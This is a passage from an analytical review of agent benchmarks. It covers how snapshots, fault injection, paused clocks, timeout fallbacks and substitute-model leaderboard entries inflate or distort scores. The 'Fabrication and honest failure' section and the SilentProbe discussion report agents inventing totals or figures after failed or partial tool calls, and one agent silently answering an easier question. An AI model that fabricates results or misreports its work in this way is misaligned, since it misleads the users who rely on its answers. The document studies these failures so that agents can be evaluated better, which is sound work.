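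Both could be true, and the experiment can't show how much each contributes. Zhu, Li and colleagues warn against treating the gap as a causal estimate of how much the web's instability lowers an agent's performance, because the snapshot also changes which documents the agent can reach and how they are presented.

If a company wants Qwen3 to answer similar questions with the same search tool and page reader, the full 34.5-point gap is inflation, because its agent will run into the same blocked pages. If the company pays for access to the sites it needs, only the part of the gap that comes from easier searching and cleaner text is inflation.

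A further run with many irrelevant pages added to the snapshot could help separate the explanations. The tester would keep the source pages available and clean all pages the same way. Blocked or missing pages still couldn't cause a failure, but the agent would have to search properly again. If Qwen3's score then fell from 59.0 to 45.0, about 14 of the 34.5 points would have come from having so few pages to search.

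The BFCL snapshot already contains some noise, so the tester would have to vary the amount. The type of noise also matters, because an agent can easily ignore a snippet on another subject but may mistake last year's list of billionaires for the current one. A score that did not fall would be weaker evidence than one that did, since the added pages might be less misleading than the live web.

The tester could also keep live search and supply a saved copy whenever a page the agent chooses fails to open, which restores access without narrowing the search. A third comparison, between raw and cleaned versions of the same saved pages, would show how much cleaning the text contributes to the score. In each case, the tester should compare results question by question, since some questions are much harder than others.

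### The case for fixed collections

BrowseComp is a 2025 benchmark that tests browsing agents with live search. BrowseComp-Plus, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, replaces the live web with a fixed collection of saved pages. According to Zhu, Li and colleagues, this work showed that a substantial portion of the original tasks had become unsolvable because pages had expired or changed. Two models tested a year apart on the live version would therefore face different tests, even though both tests would be called BrowseComp.

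A fixed collection also lets researchers change one part of the search while keeping the rest the same. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) uses BrowseComp-Plus with three search methods, from plain keyword matching to a model trained to serve agents. On the live web, pages might change between testing one method and the next.

A large gain from a snapshot on one benchmark doesn't mean that every snapshot makes tasks easy. Zhu, Li and colleagues turned BrowseComp into an offline test by combining the BrowseComp-Plus pages with new pages for the tasks that BrowseComp-Plus had dropped. The best of the four more advanced models they tried, GPT-5-mini, solved only 16.7% of the tasks, though the limit of 20 steps probably contributed to the low score.

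Some tests aren't meant to measure how well a model finds sources on the open web. *Re²Math* (2026) tests whether a model can find a theorem that is sufficient for a step in a research-level proof. It uses frozen search results because open browsing would turn the test into "open-web source hunting". The frozen results are a sensible control for measuring mathematical judgment, and they become a shortcut only if readers take the score as a measure of web research.

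In their proposal for a unified evaluation framework, Zhu, Sun and colleagues go further and want to require a stable environment before scores are compared across models or dates. Each benchmark would need an environment that is solvable, can be reset exactly and stays at a fixed version. The framework's specification would be published in numbered releases, and researchers would state which release they had followed with every score and not directly compare scores from different releases. The proposal supports its call for stable environments with the three BFCL questions on tea, the headmaster and Jon Jones, so its examples add no independent evidence to those in UniACE.

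Zhu, Sun and colleagues accept that fixed environments are less realistic. They compare testing in such environments to a written examination, and argue that a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice. Even if that is true, the argument applies only to candidates who fail. Score inflation concerns those who pass, and passing doesn't guarantee good work in practice. Their proposal partly allows for this, since they want controlled tests to complement observation of agents in real use, not replace it.

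### The case for live tools

Supporters of realistic tests argue that a fixed collection removes much of the work an agent would have to do. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks across 32 applications such as Google Calendar, Notion and the database service Snowflake. They point out that the same instruction is harder to carry out in a folder of ten mixed files than in one containing only the file the agent needs. Their tasks therefore often start from realistic conditions, such as a course with dozens of students.

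Toolathlon also gives a reason to treat messy pages as part of the test rather than as noise. Depending on the model, roughly 15 to 35% of runs included a tool result that was too long, such as the full code of a web page. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, although many of the tasks were logically simple. The runs may also have been harder in other ways. But a test that returns only 176-character records can't show whether an agent has trouble with long results.

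In *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), agents work on 95 everyday tasks, such as looking up news or stock prices, and must first find suitable tools among 527. Errors in finding tools accounted for nearly half of all failures. Giving the agents a short list of the right tools would have hidden their main weakness, much as a small set of saved web pages can hide poor searching.

A fixed set of questions also becomes a weaker test over time, because the longer it stays in use, the more likely its answers are to appear in training data. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the concern that models tested on static search benchmarks may already know the answers and use search only to confirm them.

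Defenders of fixed collections can reply that a realistic task is of little use if nobody can grade it reliably. A task whose correct answer changes from day to day can't have a permanent answer key. Mo and colleagues grade runs with a language model, and their preferred one agreed with human judges on about four runs in five. That is accurate enough to separate a strong agent from a weak one, but grading errors could easily reverse the ranking of two similar agents.

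Toolathlon offers a better solution for some tasks. Its grader is a program, and when a task concerns something that changes, such as a company's current shareholders, the program can fetch the correct answer during grading. This works only if the program can reach a reliable source.

*VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark of visual search, defends live search differently. Its questions name a date whenever the answer might change, and its logs record the search provider, the time, the queries and the ranked results. It argues that, with these safeguards, changes on the web may make a task harder but don't make it invalid. However, naming a date doesn't ensure that a model can open the pages it needs. The tea question specified April 2025, which kept the correct answer fixed, but the Forbes pages still didn't open. If a site blocks one model's run and not another's, the comparison between them also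 reflects that difference in difficulty.

Even researchers studying how agents cope with change may prefer not to use the live web. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that websites usually change over long periods, so a live study would have to repeat its experiments for just as long. CAPTCHAs and other tests designed to block bots would also interfere with the results.

The live benchmarks also hold many conditions constant. Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced Gmail with a locally run open-source mail server, because a realistic Gmail inbox would require hundreds of accounts and a reset before every run. Mo and colleagues excluded tools that need an access key and packaged the rest in a standard container, so everyone uses the same tools, though the news and prices those tools fetch still change. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but each removes something an agent may face at work, such as an expired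 key or a provider's limit on requests.

A benchmark can also support both offline and live tests. For the research tasks, Zhu, Li and colleagues wrote live and offline versions of the search tools that accept the same requests and return results in the same format, so a tester can switch between them by changing one setting. Testers can then use the offline score for repeatable comparisons and run the same tasks live to see how much of that score the agent still achieves on the web that day.

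## Test services that never fail and a world that waits

Saved pages always load, and cached APIs always respond. Benchmarks that run real websites or databases are often just as reliable, because their builders host the services and keep them running smoothly. In most benchmarks, the environment also stays unchanged while the model works out its next step, so the agent can never act too late.

Researchers test how much agents depend on reliable services with *fault injection*, which means causing errors or delays on purpose and comparing the results with an undisturbed run. Engineers have long tested ordinary software this way. The drop in an agent's score equals the inflation from stable test conditions only if the injected faults match those of real services in kind and frequency.

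### Brief faults and lasting ones

Fault-injection studies from 2026 differ widely on how much faults matter. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that most single faults did little harm. The study used multi-step BFCL tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, on simulated services. In each faulty run, a layer between the agent and the services caused one problem: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a wrong value in a normal-looking response. A run counted as recovered if it left the services' records in exactly the same state as a fault-free run by the same model.

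Agents recovered after a timeout in 59.6% of runs, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs of the same task matched. Recovery after renamed parameters (59.2%) and wrong values (60.4%) was also within the ordinary variation between runs. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. Kraishan writes both that later calls behave normally and that no retry can undo the loss of a tool, so it is unclear whether an agent could still have completed all of those tasks.

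The recovery measure also misses some harm, because the records still match if an agent reads a wrong price and passes it on to the user. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but only 58.8% of runs with a wrong value.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) reports much greater damage. They injected faults, most of them permanent, into calls to MCP tools, and the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. They tested two sizes of the open model gpt-oss in three harnesses, and the 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its score than the 20-billion-parameter one.

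How long the faults last probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, though their tasks, models and scoring also differ. An agent can overcome a brief fault by trying again. If the fault is permanent, the agent has to find another route, and sometimes there is none. The drop in scores then includes tasks that no agent could have finished, as with StableToolBench's disabled tools.

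*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) uses a cache to make such comparisons more precise. It records an agent's run with real tools, then reruns the agent with one recorded response altered. The agent gets the saved responses as long as it makes the same calls as before, and once it departs from the recording, its calls go to the live tools. A developer can therefore repeat exactly the same fault after changing the agent. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures came from agents confidently using incorrect tool outputs, not from crashes.

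Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3, so neither that study nor the one with gpt-oss covers the strongest models of 2026. *ContractBench* (2026) includes some stronger models, and one of its 33 tasks involves an API rate limit. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that task in all three of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two, GPT-5 in one and GPT-5.2 in none. These results are very weak evidence for ranking the models, because an agent with a 50% chance of passing each run would pass all three or fail all three a quarter of the time.

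### How WAREX breaks a website

Web agents have more ways to fail than agents that call APIs, since a page can load partly or look normal while its buttons do nothing. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, built a tool that adds such failures to existing benchmarks. It is a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent's browser and the websites it visits. A page request goes through these steps:

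1. The browser sends the request to the proxy instead of directly to the website.
2. The proxy decrypts the request. It can do this because the tester has told the agent's computer to trust the proxy's security certificate.
3. A script checks the tester's rules on when to cause a fault. A rule might pick out a certain address, every third visit to a page, or a random moment in the task.
4. If no rule applies, the proxy passes on the website's normal response. Otherwise it delays or replaces the response.
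5. The agent sees the resulting page and chooses its next action.

The tester doesn't have to change the agent's or the website's code. When Kara and colleagues ran the benchmarks through the proxy without any faults, runs took roughly 10% longer but success rates stayed about the same. The proxy itself therefore can't explain the large drops that followed.

The proxy simulated three kinds of fault. For a network error, it waited ten seconds and then showed an error page. For a server error, it returned the code 500, which means something has gone wrong on the website's side. For a script failure, it held back the page's JavaScript for ten seconds, which left some images or buttons missing or broken.

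All the main experiments used GPT-4o, with a different agent for each benchmark. The STeP agent attempted 660 WebArena tasks. REAL has 112 tasks on copies of sites such as Amazon and LinkedIn, and WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. "With instruction" means that the agent's prompt also included an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

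| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, with instruction | Server error | Server error, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 42.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |

Without the instruction, network errors eliminated most successes on every benchmark. On WebArena the agent gave up, often reporting that the task was infeasible, and took an average of 3.2 steps instead of 12.6. The WebVoyager agent took more steps than usual, 24.4 instead of 17.1, but achieved almost nothing.

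WebVoyager coped better with server errors partly because the harness sends the agent to Google when a page fails, and the agent can often continue from there. Kara and colleagues suggest that under network errors the model may have assumed that Google was unreachable too.

The effect of slow scripts also depended on the software around the model. Agents that controlled the browser through a program called Playwright did notably worse once delays exceeded five seconds. The WebVoyager agent, which uses another program called Selenium, did worse only when delays exceeded thirty seconds. The live sites it was tested on also load many scripts, so delaying five per task made almost no difference.

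These results are for a model from 2024, and even without faults the WebArena agent scored only 12.4%, far below the 35.8% that Kapoor and colleagues cited for STeP. A more capable agent might well try refreshing the page without being told.

### A loss that one sentence repairs

On WebVoyager, the added instruction brought success back to within a point of the fault-free score. The paper's text gives the gain under server errors as only 0.25%, but its own table shows 11 points. On WebArena, the instruction recovered about two-fifths of the loss from network errors and half of the loss from server errors. It made only a tiny difference on REAL, where the agent with it completed four tasks instead of five under network errors and ten instead of eight under server errors.

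The WebVoyager result suggests that GPT-4o could already refresh a page and carry on with the task, but didn't do so. A company that deploys the agent as originally tested should take the 40-point loss seriously, but putting the sentence in the prompt would reduce the loss from the same faults to about one point.

It is less clear that the repaired agent is robust. The instruction lists slow pages, timeouts and server errors, and includes how to handle them. The agent therefore doesn't have to diagnose the problem itself, which is part of the skill that fault injection should test. Developers can write such instructions only for faults that someone has foreseen.

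Kraishan tried a more general instruction, telling two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check whether each tool call returned what they expected. Neither detection nor recovery improved. That experiment used different models and faults, so it doesn't prove that only specific advice works, but it is evidence against the idea that any reminder to be careful would make an agent robust.

It is harder to interpret why the instruction failed on REAL. Under network errors the agent now took 19.0 steps per task, about as many as without faults, so it was no longer giving up early. Refreshing the page may have erased its progress, or the error may have kept coming back. Kara and colleagues don't state how often they injected network and server errors. If the error returned on every attempt, no agent could have succeeded.

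They also don't report a fault-free run with the instruction. Such a run would show whether the instruction helps or hinders the agent on ordinary pages, and would be the right baseline for measuring the repaired agent's remaining loss.

### How often services should fail

Kara and colleagues chose their faults from studies of real web failures published between 2005 and 2011. Those studies are good grounds for including network and server errors in a test, but they don't tell us how many of an agent's tasks will run into one today. The inflation depends heavily on that number. Let q be the share of real tasks that meet a fault, s_ok the success rate without faults, and s_fault the success rate when a fault occurs. If faults strike tasks at random, and the test is otherwise realistic, then:

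inflation = q × (s_ok − s_fault)

The agent's success rate on WebVoyager tasks was 42% without network faults and 2% in the network-error test. If every task in that test met a fault, then the fault-free score is inflated by 0.8 points when 2% of real tasks meet such a fault, and by 8 points when 20% do. The inflation reaches the full 40 points only when every real task meets one.

Some researchers set the fault rate per tool call instead of per task, which can make a test harsher than it sounds. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies rates from 0 to 0.5 to each eligible step and treats rates above 0.3 as high stress. If each call has a fault rate of p, the chance of at least one fault in n calls is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For ten calls, that is about 65% at a rate of 0.1 and about 10% at a rate of 0.01.

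*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested random tool-call failures on much longer tasks. Its agents fill gaps in a plan, such as a course timetable, using tools that look up information in fixed files. These tools normally always work, but in a separate test on the course tasks, the benchmark rejected each call by Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from February 2026, with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

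Performance was noticeably worse at 0.1 and worse still at 0.3, especially on tasks with many gaps or many misleading options. Yang and colleagues show the results as heatmaps and don't give a figure for the overall drop in their discussion. The course section has only one task for each combination of length and difficulty, so any single square in a heatmap could easily reflect chance.

Without faults, this model averages 156 steps per task across the whole benchmark. If each step is one call, it would meet about 16 rejections per task at the lower rate and 47 at the higher one. An agent could overcome them by repeating every rejected call, which at the higher rate would take about 223 steps on average, well below the limit of 600. The drop therefore suggests that the model handled rejections badly. But the benchmark also limits how often an agent may make certain queries and checks, and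 if rejected calls count towards those limits, even an agent that always retries could reach them before finishing a task.

*ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, introduces Gaia2, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone, and the platform it runs on. By default, Gaia2's noise test makes tools fail with a probability of 0.1, changes some of their descriptions, and adds ten irrelevant events per minute, such as new emails. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% without noise, 35.0% with low noise, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% with high noise.

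The increase at the low level is probably chance, but the fall at higher levels is too large to dismiss as chance. Distracting events increased along with tool failures, so the results don't show how much of the fall the failures caused. The designers chose the default rates, and another team could get a much smaller or larger drop from the same agent by choosing different ones. A company can choose better rates for its own purposes by counting how often its services fail in a normal month and how long the failures last.

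### A clock that stops while the model thinks

Most agent benchmarks pause the environment while the agent is working, so a slow agent faces the same conditions as a fast one. The ARE paper gives τ-bench and SWE-bench as examples. In Gaia2, time continues while the agent works, so friends may reply, prices may change and deadlines may pass before it acts.

Its 160 Time scenarios test this directly. In one, the user tells the agent to message some colleagues and ask who will order a cab. If nobody has replied after three minutes, the agent must order one itself. The grader accepts a timed action from 5 seconds before the correct moment to 25 seconds after it, so the agent has to place the order between 175 and 205 seconds after sending the messages.

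Suppose the agent waits for 180 seconds, checks for replies and then orders the cab. If it thinks for 20 seconds at each of the last two steps, the order goes out after 220 seconds and the agent fails. It could check earlier, but might then miss a reply that arrives just before the deadline. A model that needs 4 seconds per step would pass with the same plan.

By default, the platform stops the simulated clock while it waits for the model, then moves the clock forward by the time the model took to respond. In *instant mode*, every action takes one simulated second, however long the model takes to respond. In this mode, the slow agent in the example would order the cab after about 182 seconds and pass.

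*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same benchmark, reports results for the Time scenarios in both modes. Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% in the default mode to 26.7% in instant mode. GPT-5 at its "high" setting, which makes the model reason at length before each step, rose from 0.0% to 34.4%. Models that respond quickly gained less, as expected if thinking time was the main obstacle.

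This comparison isolates its cause better than the snapshot experiments do, because the tasks, model and harness stay the same and only the clock changes. GPT-5 beats Sonnet in instant mode, where thinking takes no time, but loses to it when thinking does take time. Someone who used the instant-mode scores to choose between them for urgent tasks would therefore pick the wrong one.

GPT-5's results at different reasoning settings show the trade-off within one model. On Execution tasks, which require a series of changes such as updating many contacts, its score rose from 31.9% with minimal reasoning to 52.7% with low and 69.2% with high. On the Time tasks, it fell from 5.2% to 2.3% and then to zero. More reasoning doesn't always lower the Time score. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 8.5% with extended thinking and 8.1% without it. Froger and colleagues note that the thinking version writes more at each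 step but needs fewer steps, which may have made up for the delay.

If users need an assistant to react within seconds, the instant-mode score of GPT-5 (high) is inflated by the full 34.4 points. A minute of thought does no harm to a report due tomorrow morning, so a test that stops the clock while the model thinks is fair in that case. Gaia2's deadlines are unusually tight because its designers limited Time scenarios to five minutes so that they would be easier to write and grade. The default score also depends on the computers that run the model, so a faster service could raise it without any change to the model.

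Slow thinking can also matter in tasks without a stated deadline, since information may go out of date while the agent works. A test whose data never expire can't reveal this weakness. *ContractBench* classifies the reasons for failure on its 33 tasks. For mid-range models, the main problem was using a wrong value. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, two of the strongest models tested, the main problem was letting a value expire before using it.

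The standard harness partly explains the low default scores in Gaia2. Some Time scenarios require several actions within a few seconds, but the harness allows only one tool call per step, so a model may run out of time even when it chooses the right actions.

Even the default mode protects agents from some delays. It advances the simulated clock only by the time the model takes to respond, so the simulated world pauses during outages and rate limits at the company that runs the model. Meta's researchers also tried runs in real time, where models accessed through other companies' APIs scored lower, largely because rate limits delayed the agents. They left out those results because they could not reproduce them.

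## What happens when a tool call times out

Most of the injected faults described so far lowered scores. A timeout can also raise one, if it pushes the agent onto an easier route than the one the task is meant to test. The harness reacts to the missing reply first. If it reports the failure to the model, the model then chooses how to continue. (This concerns limits on single calls. A limit on a whole run usually ends the work instead.)

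### What the harness can do

Suppose the agent looking for the cheapest flight from Boston to Lisbon has sent its request, and after a minute the flight-search API still hasn't replied. The harness could:

- send the same request again;
- return an older response from a cache;
- send the request to a different search service;
- switch to a simpler plan;
- hand the task to another model;
- tell the model that the call failed.

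The model may never find out that a tool call timed out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a harness that tries its main search service, then a backup service, then cached results, and tells the model that search is unavailable only when all of these have failed. An agent looking up fares in a test with this setup might receive last week's prices from the cache and have no reason to doubt them.

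*ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of long tool-using tasks, reports timeouts to the model more openly. If a tool takes longer than 60 seconds, the harness returns an error message and the run continues. But when the model repeats a call with identical arguments, the harness returns the stored result of the first call instead of running the tool again. If it stores timeout errors too, repeating the same call can't help, as with the cached errors described earlier. By contrast, the harness retries its own requests to the language model up to five times after a temporary error.

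*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2026) describes EffGen, an open-source harness for small language models. If something fails during a task, EffGen's documented fallbacks are to try another tool, continue with partial results, or run the task again with a simpler plan and a single agent. The harness normally estimates a task's complexity before starting, from features such as the length of the request and the tools it seems to need. It then gives a simple task to one agent and splits a complex one into subtasks.

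A pass means something different under each fallback. Suppose the task is to find the cheapest of three airlines, EffGen splits it into three searches, and one search times out. If another tool supplies the missing fare, the agent still compares all three. If the harness continues with partial results, the agent compares only two and passes whenever the missing airline wasn't the cheapest, which happens two times in three if each airline is equally likely to be cheapest. If a single agent redoes the whole task, a pass is no longer evidence that splitting tasks works. Srivastava and colleagues report that choosing the plan by complexity improved results by 3.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 7.9% for a 32-billion-parameter one. A test in which many tasks fell back to the single-agent plan would be a poor measure of that benefit.

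Fallbacks also make tool failures hard to see in the final results. In tests of *MuninAI* (2026), a self-hosted agent for research groups, 3.3 to 7.4% of tool calls returned an error or an unusable result, depending on the model. The harness repeated the call, switched to another source, or continued with the evidence it already had. Every affected question still received a final answer, so the completion rate does not reflect these failures.

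### What the model can do

If the model is notified of the failure, it can repeat the call or look for another source. It can also answer without the missing information. In the flight example, it might name an airline from memory, choose the cheapest fare among the results that arrived, or rely on an old travel article about budget airlines. Or it can say that it couldn't get the fares.

Most graders give the agent no credit for admitting failure. A wrong guess also scores zero, so guessing has a higher expected score as long as the guess has some chance of being right. Designers can discourage this in the prompt. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of agents with unreliable tools, the fallback prompt for the final answer makes successful tool outputs the "sole source of truth". Another prompt, for a second attempt after a failed one, tells the agent not to answer from memory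 alone. (The second attempt has an advantage of its own, since the agent now knows that its first attempt failed.)

A model's behaviour after a failure can depend heavily on what the harness allows. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested seven open models on an API that ignored part of a request and returned a wrong count without reporting an error. The agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs. Warning them that the count had failed a consistency check lowered this only to 70.1%. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the rate fell to 18.2%, and when the harness withheld the suspect count, it fell to 1.7%. The agents avoided mistakes mainly by declining to answer rather than by finding the right count, so their scores would barely rise on a benchmark that counts only correct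 answers.

### How a worse network can raise a score

A fallback inflates a score when the easier route passes the grader and readers credit the pass to the skill that the agent didn't use. Let t be the share of tasks in which the intended call times out, a the success rate of the intended route, and b the success rate of the substitute. If timeouts strike tasks at random, then:

score = (1 − t) × a + t × b

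If 30% of tasks hit a timeout (t = 0.3), and the agent succeeds on 50% of tasks by the intended route (a = 0.5) and 80% with the substitute (b = 0.8), the score is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59. Without timeouts it would be 0.50, so they add nine percentage points. In general, timeouts change the score by t × (b − a), which is positive only if the substitute works better than the intended route. With b = 0.2, the same timeouts would lower the score to 0.41.

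A substitute can work better than the tool itself when the answer is well known but the tool is awkward to use. In the live-web run about Worth School, the agent had the right name but never confirmed it. The run would have passed if the harness had made the agent answer from memory after the first blocked page.

How much the score is inflated again depends on what it should predict. The table compares the score of 0.59 with four possible targets.

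| What the score should predict | Expected success | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The intended route alone | 0.50 | 9 points |
| The whole agent, with timeouts in 30% of tasks | 0.59 | none |
| The whole agent, with timeouts in 5% of tasks | 0.515 | 7.5 points |
| The whole agent, with timeouts in 30% of tasks, where the substitute succeeds only 20% of the time | 0.41 | 18 points |

The last case could arise if the test's answers are old facts that the model remembers, while users ask about current ones.

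Timeouts in real tests are unlikely to be random. A request for a large amount of data is more likely to time out than a small one, and the task behind it may also be harder. The agent's success rate on the tasks that did not time out may therefore be higher than it would have been on the others without the fallback. If so, a tester who uses that rate as an estimate for the whole test will underestimate how much the fallback helped.

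### Fabrication and honest failure

Three studies from 2026 measure how agents behave after a failure. They do not measure score inflation, although the third also compares scores with and without timeouts.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, small databases and a local web server. They caused nine kinds of fault, one kind per run, and designed every task so that the agent could still reach the answer another way. After a timeout, a repeated call succeeded half the time. A language model compared each final answer with the known correct one and sorted the runs into three groups. *Fabricated* means the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and *honest failure* means it reported the problem or gave no result. The table shows percentages of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

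| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 55.2 | 25.9 |

After timeouts, the four agents together were correct in 60.0% of runs, fabricated an answer in 14.7% and failed honestly in 25.3%. They fabricated much more often, in 38.3% of runs, when a tool returned only part of the data without an error. In one case an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. When the operating system denied access to a file, the agents failed honestly in 78.1% of runs. An instruction never to invent values reduced the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but didn't help with partial data, presumably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

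These results aren't enough to determine b, because Kaynar and colleagues count valid workarounds as correct, and the 60.0% after timeouts therefore includes successes from both repeated calls and other routes. The substitutes available to their agents also differ from those in many benchmarks. The databases were made for the tasks, so a model couldn't remember their contents from training, and an invented total would almost certainly fail. A model that answers from memory has a much better chance on a question about a public fact. A grader without an answer key might even accept the $32,000, since it agrees with the data the tool returned.

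In the second study, the tools failed without reporting an error. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on commercial data services, some of which return an empty list when they don't recognise a search term. One service let users filter people by department but documented only one of its accepted values, "executive". The models chose an unaccepted value in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the accepted values to the tool's machine-readable description, the models chose an unaccepted value in none of 89 attempts.

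The study also followed 192 runs to the final answer, and 94 of them ended on an empty result. In 11 of those 94, the agent tried a different value before answering but never recovered any records. The agents typically tried near-synonyms, such as "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", none of which the service accepted. These failures are therefore weak evidence about the models' ability to recover, because the agents had no good way to find the right term.

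Agents that got an empty list often gave an answer anyway. In 41% of cases they told the user there were no matching records, and in 12% they invented a figure. One model answered from memory that "5 to 7 million engineers" work at US companies. Another removed the filter during its search and got 42.6 million records, so it answered a much easier question than the one it was asked.

An empty list isn't a timeout. It looks like a normal response, so a harness that switches tools only after errors would not react to it. Li and colleagues therefore add evidence about the choices that models make, but not about how often a harness's fallback turns a failure into a pass. (They disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, the company whose gateway they used to reach the services.)

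### Forced timeouts that raised accuracy

The third study comes closest to directly measuring how much timeouts inflate scores, because it ran the same cases with and without them. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, asked agents to work out the value-added tax on 40 invented transactions. The task has five steps, such as classifying the goods and looking up the rate, and a rule-based program supplies the correct answers.

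Santos compared a plain agent with four designs in which a coordinating program divides the five steps among one, two, three or five workers. All used the same model family, and each design attempted every case five times. In the timeout test, the harness cut off one worker's call to the language model (not to a tool) as if the call had reached its 120-second limit, then let the design recover as usual.

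| Design | Accuracy without timeout (%) | Accuracy with forced timeout (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 75.5 | 73.5 | −2.0 (−11.0 to 6.5) |
| One worker | 72.0 | 88.0 | +16.0 (6.5 to 26.5) |
| Two workers | 83.0 | 81.0 | −2.0 (−9.0 to 4.5) |
| Three workers | 83.0 | 83.5 | +0.5 (−3.0 to 4.5) |
| Five workers | 77.0 | 77.5 | +0.5 (−5.5 to 6.5) |

The one-worker design became much more accurate, going from the worst of the five to the best, and used about 2.9 times as many tokens. Santos attributes the gain to how much work the worker had to repeat. Its single call covers all five steps, so recovery meant about two further attempts at the whole case, and the harness kept a result that passed its checks for required fields, cited rules and consistency. The designs with several workers repeated only part of the work.

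The cost fits this explanation, but Santos came up with it after seeing the result and calls the study a pilot. The gain is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

As a measure of how the one-worker design performs when nothing times out, 88.0% is 16 points too high. If only one case in ten met such a timeout, the formula would put the excess at 1.6 points. But the agent improved its score by attempting the same task more often with the same checks, not by taking an easier route, and a company could get that improvement at any time by paying for the extra attempts. The experiment therefore shows that timeouts can raise a score, but not that recall or a simpler method did so.

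In a separate test, the rate-lookup tool returned an error on its first use in eight of the 40 cases and then worked again. Changes in accuracy ranged from −1.5 to +4.0 points across the five designs, and every interval included zero. A brief tool failure followed by a successful retry seems to have had little effect, in line with Kraishan's results for single timeouts.

Santos also ran into an unplanned fallback. One part of the study was meant to test the plain agent with a longer, tuned prompt, but the tuning step had not run and the harness silently used the ordinary prompt. If nobody had noticed, the study would have reported the ordinary prompt's score as the tuned prompt's. Santos repeated those runs and changed the harness to stop with an error when the tuned prompt is missing.

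### Leaderboard entries with a substitute model

Some harnesses and model providers can replace the model itself. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, lists "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)", where "max" is the reasoning effort setting. A reader might assume that another model is used when Opus 5.5 takes too long.

For related Claude models, a safety flag rather than a timeout triggers the fallback. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 with an Anthropic mechanism that can send flagged messages, for example about cybersecurity or biology, to Claude Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated Fable 5.1 in September, the substitute was either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The label on the Opus 5.5 entry probably refers to the same mechanism, but it doesn't specify the trigger or the substitute.

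Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* labels the Fable versions "Default Fallback" but not the Opus versions. A reader who compares Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 therefore can't assume both were tested in the same way.

When Fable 5 was tested on the Artificial Analysis index, about 8% of tasks fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in ordinary use. Rates per task and per session aren't directly comparable, but the index contains many science questions, which triggered most of the fallbacks. A test can therefore use the fallback more often than customers would.

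On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback on 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 alone scored about 46% on the exam. If it did equally well on the questions it took over, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points, and Fable was right on about 54% of the questions it answered itself. Counting the fallback questions as failures would have given about 49%. The fallback therefore raises the score compared with a refusal, but may lower it compared with Fable answering every question itself.

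Evaluators disagreed about which score to publish. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes "pure" evaluations, which try to exclude the influence of Opus 4.8, from "practical" ones, which include refusals and fallbacks. The testing company Vals AI published both sets of results. The two models' work was sometimes hard to separate because the coding tool Claude Code recorded a switch between them in a separate log entry, not in the answer.

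A score with fallback measures the named model, the safety filter and the substitute model together as one service. That is useful to a customer who will buy the same service. It is much less useful for judging what Fable itself can do in biology or cybersecurity, where another model is most likely to have given the answer.

### Whether a good fallback should count

One could object to calling any of this inflation, because choosing a good fallback is a skill. Real tools fail, and a traveller who wants a cheap ticket doesn't care which service found it. An agent that gives up after one timeout is worse than one that finds another source, so it should score lower.

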